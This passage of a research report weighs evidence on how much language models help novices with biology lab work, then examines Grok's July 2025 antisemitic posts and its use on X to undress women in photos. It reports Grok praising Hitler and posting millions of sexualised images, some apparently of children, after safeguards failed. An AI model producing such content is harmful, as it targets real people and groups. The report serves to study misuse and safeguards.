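| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

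The models made no significant difference to the core tasks. The difference in cell culture for the whole group fell just short of statistical significance, and people with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference was significant among regular attenders. But excluding dropouts makes the two groups less comparable, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit.

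People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for every step except the last one in cloning, the share of people who completed it was higher in the model group. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

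The researchers had planned for many more completions, with success rates of 18.8% for the internet group and 40.4% for the model group. They also surveyed subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record), who expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%.

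The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one analysis, which assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. The many results from cell culture can then help to estimate the effect on tasks that hardly anyone completed. The researchers estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it's the best single estimate from the trial, and it makes a modest benefit more likely than none and a very large one unlikely.

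These figures don't measure a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus. The trial made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, or some training.

### Where the models' help ran out

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a model can often give more information about a failed experiment from a photo of it.

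People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This seems to count against poor elicitation as the explanation, but only weakly, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit from asking.

The model group also lost confidence in the models between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

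The transcripts suggest that the models' usefulness depended on the task. Participants readily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For cloning, they needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and the models often did this incorrectly. As a result, participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

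Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked more closely at the cloning task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, they used transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find the stage at which people in the model group failed.

| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
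| Used a correct selection in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as asking for the right materials, because it included people who had also asked for several wrong items. By that count, about one in five people with a workable plan succeeded, and poor hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. By the new count, 29 people had a workable plan and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

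Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 48% got through the planning stage, and 41% of those then succeeded at the bench, so the two stages were about equally hard. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench.

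The planning failures are harder to divide between the models and their users. Rodriguez and colleagues expected the models to give correct planning advice if people supplied enough context, since the planning needed only a computer. They found that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and that the older models did much worse with badly written prompts. The failures therefore included both limits of the models and failures of elicitation.

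### Written tests at a computer

Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, found a much larger benefit when novices didn't need to work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and coding problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The novices had either the internet alone or the internet plus a choice of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. These models were from roughly the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

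Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy was about 5% among novices without models and just over 17% among those with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. They describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The benefit varied a good deal between tests:

| Average score (%) | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
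| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| A coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 |

On Long-Form Virology, the researchers gave all participants the published paper that the task was based on, and the models did not help. This suggests that on some of the other tests, the models helped mainly by finding information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for this test, so the comparison may not be fair.

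Novices with models outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and a test score doesn't measure the practical judgement an expert brings to a laboratory.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the two groups did equally well.

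Novices scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. However, the researchers stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants found full questions from it online.

Some novices probably lost marks by trusting the models too little, since participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who can't judge the biology may easily replace a right answer with a wrong one. On these tests, many novices would have done better to copy the model's answers. But in the Active Site trial, people who copied a wrong recommendation about materials could lose days of work.

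The samples were small and mixed. The results on the six written benchmarks come from only ten people, none with a science background. They took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, typically one each, with or without models. Some participants had worked on testing language models before, so they may have been better at prompting than most novices.

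Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. They used language models to classify what participants wrote, and counted those who gave no sign of difficulty. Their percentages for participants' behaviour fit a total of 77, but the study had 57 people, so they probably counted some more than once.

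The figure shows that safeguards rarely interfered with answering biology test questions, many of which a student might reasonably ask, but not how often those safeguards would have stopped someone who asked for help with an attack.

Safeguards have also changed since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one underlying model with different sets of safeguards. An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while every version with the full public safeguards refused all of them. OpenAI then updated the version without classifiers to refuse them too. The comparison with the early version is a fairly clean example of the software around a model blocking a capability the model still has.

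### Why the two studies disagree

The laboratory trial and the written tests gave very different estimates, partly because the researchers expressed them differently. Converting the odds ratios from the written tests to ratios of success rates, assuming a baseline success rate of 5%, gives an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. This just overlaps the laboratory trial's pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

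The starting points also differed. When 5% of answers are right without a model, accuracy can rise up to 20-fold. More than half of the internet group completed cell culture, so the success rate would have less than doubled even if everyone using a model had succeeded.

The kind of task probably explains most of the rest. On a written test, the participant is finished once the right answer is on the screen, but in the laboratory the participant still has to use that answer, and a mistake days later can ruin the result. Different things also limited how useful the models were. On the written tests, users often didn't get all the information the models could provide, whereas in cloning the models' answers were often wrong.

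Evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems at first to contradict the Active Site trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus, and that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments.

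The first finding, about writing a protocol, fits the large effects that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks. The finding about laboratory tasks doesn't include how many novices would have succeeded with the internet alone. In the Active Site trial, 55% of novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. AISI's results are a good reason not to treat the Active Site trial as proof that novices can't do this work, but they don't provide a competing estimate of uplift in the laboratory.

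### Whether a better interface would help

If models alone score almost twice as high as the novices using them, a better interface could plausibly close that gap on written tests. An app could ask for missing details, invite users to upload an image, or show how confident the model is so users know when not to overrule it. The Active Site researchers suggest that novices may need interfaces that guide their prompts or demonstrate techniques visually.

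Neither study tested this, because neither compared two interfaces for the same model. The gap between a model's performance and its users' performance also doesn't measure how much an interface could help, because part of the gap might disappear if users had more practice or were told to trust the model more.

In laboratory work, the gap between what a model can do alone and what novices can do with it can't be measured, because a model in a chat window can't do the experiment alone. Better elicitation could have helped some of the 31 people who asked for materials but never had a workable plan. But a smoother interface wouldn't have helped where the model would have answered even a perfect question incorrectly.

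*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides some evidence that newer models have knowledge they don't use. The researchers gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, which the researchers had based on the laboratory's actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they hadn't applied.

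But someone has to know which hint to give. Hua and colleagues' system prompt for medical conversations worked without any facts about the patient, and developers can easily build such general instructions into an app. A hint about a particular experiment is much harder to build in, and a novice is the person least able to supply it.

The rival explanation is that hands-on skill limits novices whatever the model tells them. Biologists call this skill *tacit knowledge*, know-how usually picked up by practice and by watching others. The trial's clearest evidence for this explanation is the 17 people who had a workable plan for cloning and still failed. Experienced researchers also get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a survey of the evidence by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.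 Those researchers already know what to ask, so poor questions can't be the whole explanation.

The cell culture results count against the stronger versions of this view. The Active Site researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but most participants managed it, including most of those without AI. Both groups rated YouTube highly, and they may well have learned from videos part of what a mentor would normally teach. Hands-on skill is a barrier, but novices can evidently learn some of it from a screen.

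On this evidence, a better interface would probably help novices more with planning and troubleshooting than with the physical work. By the rough calculation above, fixing every planning error in cloning might have roughly doubled the number of successes, but a better model would have fixed some of those errors with the same interface. To separate the interface's effect from the model's, researchers could give people harmless tasks and randomly assign them a plain chat window or a guided interface for the same model. Progress through the steps would be a better measure than final success, because so few people finish.

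### How far the 2025 results apply to later models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a newer trial of novices in a laboratory. The most direct evidence on later models comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that held people back in the cloning task. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but their laboratory success rate comes from only 29 people, and better advice might just move more of the failures to a later stage.

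In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial of written plans with 33 biologists who had doctorates. Those with models averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Experts can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so this result is weak evidence of how novices would perform.

Models tested alone still show limits. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on adapting published laboratory protocols for new experiments, with tasks based on changes scientists had really made. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores compared with earlier models, and no clear jump in ability.

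AI companies are now testing how much laboratory work a model could do without a person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra planned and carried out simulated experiments on harmless organisms. If models can eventually direct laboratory equipment reliably, a novice's clumsiness will matter less. A simulation can't show that models can do this, because it leaves out the physical mishaps that ruined so many attempts in the Active Site trial.

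Anthropic's recent position is less reassuring than the 2025 trial might suggest. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic states in its risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't yet meet a higher threshold, which covers AI that can replace scarce human expertise.

The 5.2% success rate with models is therefore an outdated estimate of what novices could do now. The 6.6% rate for people with only the internet should stay accurate longer, since it doesn't depend on which models are available. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues in the METR post that this baseline is among the trial's most useful results, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided.

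Even a large rise in uplift would not raise the overall risk by the same factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That makes sense if most of the danger comes from people who already have some training, or if other obstacles, such as getting the materials, would still stop many novices.

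Righetti would like a new trial about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that testing an additional model is fairly easy once the participants are in place. He also warns that it may take months for people to learn to use a model well and for other companies to build tools on it. A trial that starts as soon as a model comes out could therefore underestimate what novices will be able to do with the same model a year later.

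## Grok's instructions in July 2025

A novice in the biology trials had to get good advice out of a model and then carry it out by hand. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, takes much less effort to use. Anyone can tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies in public under its own name. On 8 July 2025, some of those replies praised Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed a few lines of text in the bot's instructions. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's apology, which called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". If xAI is right, a small change to the instructions caused these replies while the model stayed the same.

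### Sixteen hours

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that prepares requests for the bot. According to xAI's full statement, reproduced on the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies*, the update accidentally added instructions that the company had stopped using. xAI singled out three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

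An account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and it used a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also began calling itself "MechaHitler". In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), members of the US Congress complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

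xAI noticed the replies that morning but left the bot running until about 3:13 pm, 16 hours after the update, when it switched the bot off because of growing abuse. It then deleted the instructions and simulated the threads that had set Grok off, to check that the problem was gone. xAI says it normally tests the bot, including its system prompt, against the range of personas on X before releasing a change. It didn't explain why those tests had missed this one.

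### The May incident

xAI had blamed a prompt before. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about baseball and a picture of a dog. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. The next day Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect, because the modified prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives.

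xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. But it never published the modified prompt itself, as *Don't Change My View* points out, so nobody outside the company can test what it does.

The May prompt affected Grok's answers even without provocation, for example when a user asked about a baseball player's pay. According to xAI, the effect of the July instructions depended much more on what other people had written.

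### How the instructions and the posts combined

When someone tags Grok, the model receives its instructions together with posts from the thread. An instruction to match the thread's tone therefore gives strangers some control over how the bot writes. This is harmless in a thread about gardening, but in a hateful thread it pushes the bot towards hateful replies. The instruction not to fear offending people also removes a reason to hold back. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next reply has an even worse example to match. The same can happen in a long private conversation, but on X many people can add to the input.

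The bot also published its replies without human review. In a private chat window, each offensive answer given under the same instructions would have reached one person, often someone who had been trying to get it. On X, anyone following the thread could see it, and the attention probably attracted more people who wanted to provoke the bot. In the misuse formula, the instructions raised the chance of success, the publicity probably raised the number of attempts, and public posting raised the harm from each success.

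Grok also matched users' tone outside those 16 hours. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations involving Grok on X between March and October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. The researchers read all 366 and found that two common triggers were users telling Grok to play a character and Grok copying a user's hostile or profane style. In one case, a user asked Grok to translate a condolence message about floods in Nepal in the style of Snoop Dogg with added swearing, and Grok did so.

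The 0.09% rate is a poor measure of what happened in July. The software found no threats or attacks on identity groups, even though the period it covered includes the Hitler posts. X had deleted many of those posts, and Migliarini and colleagues collected only about 150 conversations for every six hours of the month. They describe their rate as a lower bound.

### Whether the instructions explain the posts

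xAI says it found the three lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour stops. This is the right experiment, but xAI didn't publish the results. Outsiders therefore have to judge the explanation mostly by the timing and by what Grok wrote.

The timing is awkward for xAI:

| Date in 2025 | Change at xAI | Grok's posts |
|---|---|---|
| June | | Calls claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic |
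| 4 July | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly" | |
| 4–6 July | Public prompt tells Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | |
| By 6 July | | Repeats a trope about Jewish executives in Hollywood |
| 7 July, 11 pm | Old instructions enter the prompt | |
| 8 July | xAI switches the bot off at 3:13 pm | Praises Hitler |
| 9 July | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 | |

The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes a reply about Hollywood that Grok gave roughly a day or more before the update that xAI blames. A user had asked a leading question about whether a particular group ran the industry. Grok had rejected this kind of claim in June, according to eWeek, so something had changed before the update that xAI's explanation doesn't cover.

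The public prompt is an obvious possible cause of Grok's behavior. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was already reporting complaints about the prompt's new line on media bias. But the line about "politically incorrect" claims probably wasn't enough by itself. *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (The Decoder) reports that xAI's revised prompt still allowed such claims if they had good empirical support, and Grok doesn't seem to have produced a similar run of posts in the days that followed. However, xAI had also changed the model by then.

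xAI may also have changed the model itself before the incident. Read argues in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that a new prompt generally can't change a chatbot's personality so completely. He relays two other theories: that xAI had retrained Grok on "politically incorrect" claims that Musk had asked X users to send in, or that Grok 4 was already running on X before its official launch. Read admits that he is speculating, and retraining is slow and expensive. But Musk didn't make clear in his 4 July announcement what had improved, so a model change remains possible.

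The posts also only partly fit xAI's explanation. Czopek describes the Steinberg post as a cruel attack on dead children, with nothing antisemitic in it for Grok to copy. Grok's reply picked up on the surname, and its antisemitism came either from Grok's training or from other posts it had been given. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) adds that some replies contained Nazi references that users hadn't prompted.

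xAI is probably right that what it changed on the night of 7 July was code and instructions, not the model. It doesn't follow that the model had nothing to do with the result, because a prompt can only bring out behaviour that a model is disposed to produce. Musk himself said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds at least partly like a fault in the model.

### Tests on Grok and other models

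The New York Times came closest to repeating the experiment in public. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political survey questions through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

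FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a Times analysis which found that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those from ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts changed the political slant of Grok's answers, but weaker evidence about its behaviour on 8 July, because survey questions contain no hostile thread for the model to imitate.

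No one seems to have published a test of the July instructions on other companies' models. In a related study, *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett added hidden instructions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, such as telling the model to believe a political conspiracy theory and let it subtly guide its answers. They correctly separated altered prompts from unaltered ones in 95% to 100% of cases by testing statistically whether the models' answers to general questions had changed.

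So other models also respond to hidden ideological instructions. But the test detects any change in the answers, harmful or not, and even a typo in a prompt can trigger it. The test doesn't show whether GPT-4o or Claude would have praised Hitler if given xAI's instructions.

Some evidence suggests they would have resisted better. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six models detected antisemitism and other extremism. Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21, the lowest of the six, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. The evidence is weak because the tests took place after the incident and measured whether models recognise hate speech, not whether they refuse to write it.

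*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives mixed evidence about Grok's own tendencies. In July 2026, Grok 4.3 was the only system whose answers about gun control mirrored the identity that users had shown in an earlier discussion of abortion. But in February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question about abortion. If the model behind the July 2025 posts was much like Grok 3, it rarely took a position when asked plain questions, which favours xAI's explanation.

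For a proper test, researchers would give several models the same threads, with and without the three lines. If the lines made every model write hateful replies, the instructions would be the main cause. If only Grok wrote them, a good share of the cause would lie in the model. Outsiders can no longer run the most important part of the test, the one on Grok 3, because xAI has withdrawn that model.

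### One model name and two opposite ratings

xAI also said that the July problem affected no other service that used a Grok model. That would mean the same model was praising Hitler on X while behaving normally elsewhere. Nobody outside xAI appears to have checked this at the time, but Scarso and colleagues later found a large difference between two routes to a Grok model on a less extreme subject.

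Researchers asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution, then claimed that migration and mixing weaken an evolved solidarity within ethnic groups. Mainstream biology rejects that claim. Every model gave sensible ratings to two control statements, one sound and one long refuted. The researchers sent the API requests by program, with randomness set to zero, and entered the web requests by hand.

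In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the pseudo-scientific statement an average score of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In February 2026, the API average was 75.0, but on the web 13 of 15 runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42. The table shows the February averages for all the models tested through both the API and the web.

| Average rating, February 2026 | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
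| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

The gaps for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were under three points in February but had sometimes been larger before. In early November, GPT-4.1 averaged 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web. In all 15 web runs later that month, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating, but through the API it gave 25 every time.

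Scarso and colleagues interpret Grok's zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgement, partly because they came without reasoning. But the prompt specified a single number with no explanation, so a working model that rejected the claim should also have returned a bare zero. Their better evidence for a breakdown is a run in which Grok answered 40 and then added a 0. Whatever the cause, a web user in February was less likely than an API user to see Grok endorse the claim.

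An earlier shift suggests that the model itself may sometimes have been different. In October 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave ratings anywhere from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8. The researchers call this a silent patch and mention a post, shared by Musk, about an update to Grok's system prompts. However, Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 through the API later that month, so the website could have started sending requests to that model rather than just changing the instructions.

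The February comparison has the same weakness, since models with the same name may not have the same weights. It also used only one contested statement, in one wording, with 15 web runs for Grok 4.1 Fast. The results show that an API test could badly mislead someone about what Grok's web users saw that week, but they don't show how Grok treats pseudo-science in general.

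## Grok's image editing on X

By May 2025, people on X were using Grok's image editing to undress women in photos. At the end of that year, the number of images Grok posted rose about 14-fold within days. X added an edit button, Musk promoted the feature and Grok's safeguards failed at almost the same time, so the causes of the rise are hard to separate. Grok could already do much of this editing in May, though, which suggests that the interface played a part.

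### From the first reports to the block

Maiberg (2025) broke the story on 6 May for the news site 404 Media, in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*. When users replied to a woman's photo with words such as "remove her clothes", Grok posted an edited photo of her in lingerie or a bikini in the same thread. It refused to show anyone fully naked, according to Newcombe's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. After 404 Media's report, Grok began to answer such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

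| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | 404 Media reports that Grok undresses women in photos |
| August | xAI adds a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content |
| 20–22 December | More users get revealing images from Grok, then have it make the clothes transparent |
| 24 December | Musk announces a feature for editing images and videos on X |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
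| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image feature to paying users |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing |

Most of the winter dates come from a running timeline by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*. Sources disagree about two of them. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, dates the launch of the edit feature to 29 December, five days after Musk announced it. X may have released it gradually. The New York Times dates the limit to paying users to 8 January, while CCDH and Harrison Dupré give 9 January. Time zones could explain the one-day difference.

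### What the counts measure

The best before-and-after figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article that used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, raising the daily average from about 35,000 to about 490,000.

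Those totals include images of every kind. Nobody seems to have published the share that was sexualised in the earlier nine days, so the rise in sexualised images could be larger or smaller than 14-fold. There are two main estimates for the later period.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted | Over 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
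| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The two estimates are compatible, because the Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure. CCDH also used a broad definition that included any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X, so it is not a neutral party, but other counts roughly match its findings. In a separate sample of more than 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% showed people in minimal attire and that 81% of those people were women. Images of women in minimal attire therefore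 made up about 43% of the sample, close to the Times's 41%.

The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The Times's estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's at 11,400. But according to TechSpot, Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%, so the share depends a lot on how a researcher defines "sexualised" and which images they collect.

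CCDH estimated its totals by scaling up from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million, so each sampled image represents about 231 on X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, which scales up to 3,002,712, and 101 that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

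Another random sample would have given slightly different numbers. For a rare category like the images of children, the standard error of the count is roughly its square root, here about 10. The 95% interval is therefore about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The interval for all sexualised images is proportionally narrower, at 2.97 to 3.03 million. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range. Some of these images may fall outside the legal definition of abuse material because CCDH's definition includes swimwear.

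The intervals account only for sampling error. CCDH used an AI tool to help sort the images, and age is hard to judge from a picture. If the sorting wrongly flagged one image in a thousand, that would account for 20 of the 101. It could also have missed some.

Neither estimate measures how many of the people shown had consented. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell an edited photo of a real woman from a picture of an invented one. Some users may also have asked for pictures of themselves. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted on the day of publication that CCDH had not said how many images lacked consent, but the OECD entry on the incident calls all three million non-consensual.

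The requests are better evidence that people were targeting real photos. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed public requests made to Grok over ten minutes on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people in photographs into bikinis. Probably few of the people pictured had agreed, but Reuters didn't report how many.

### Why the number rose

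The edit button may have mattered more for showing millions of people that they could edit a stranger's photo than for saving them effort. It probably saved less effort than it seems. In May, users had been able to get revealing images by tagging Grok under a photo and typing a few words, and some were doing so again before Musk announced the new feature. The Times counted images that Grok's public account had posted, often in answer to written requests, so it isn't clear how many came from the button.

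The two image totals can be used to roughly separate the effect of the launch from that of Musk's posts. CCDH's period began two days earlier than the Times's, and its total is larger by about 120,000 to 220,000 images. If the two datasets are comparable, Grok posted 60,000 to 110,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, at least double the 13,000 to 27,000 a day of the week before. After that, the average rose to 490,000 a day. By these numbers, use was already growing before Musk's posts and grew far more after them. However, a 5% difference in how the two organisations counted images could account for all of the earlier growth.

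Musk's posts on 31 December were probably an important cause of the surge in interest. Conger and colleagues write that interest exploded that day, when Musk shared the bikini picture and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. But Harrison Dupré dates the trend's start to 28–31 December, so Musk may have joined a trend that was already spreading. Every public reply also showed the feature to people reading the thread, and news coverage reached many more.

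More people were also using X, whose head of product reported the highest engagement in the company's history in early January. But X was already very large, so record traffic can't plausibly explain a 14-fold rise. Most of the increase must have come from people making more requests or from more of those requests succeeding.

Grok was already posting edited photos in public in May, so public posting can't explain the timing of the surge. There is also no sign that X lowered the feature's price in December. Public posting and a low price could still have made the surge larger once it began. Public posting also made each image more harmful, because a woman might find the picture under her own post, where her friends and colleagues could see it.

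Grok's filters had clearly become less effective after May. In May it refused requests for full nudity, and after the press report it refused milder requests too. By late December users were getting images of people in transparent clothing. On 2 or 3 January Grok posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", which many outlets quoted. But this was a chatbot's reply to users, and a chatbot can produce an apology without any information about the cause.

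xAI may also have changed the image model between May and December. More realistic results would have attracted more people, and a new model might have refused less. But a model change could explain a jump over a few days only if xAI released it that same week. Other companies' models could do something similar. WIRED found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, recount. Neither of those chatbots was posting the results under the woman's own photo on a social network.

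### What each restriction changed

X's restrictions are more informative than the launch, because they changed fewer things at once.

| Restriction | What stayed possible | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
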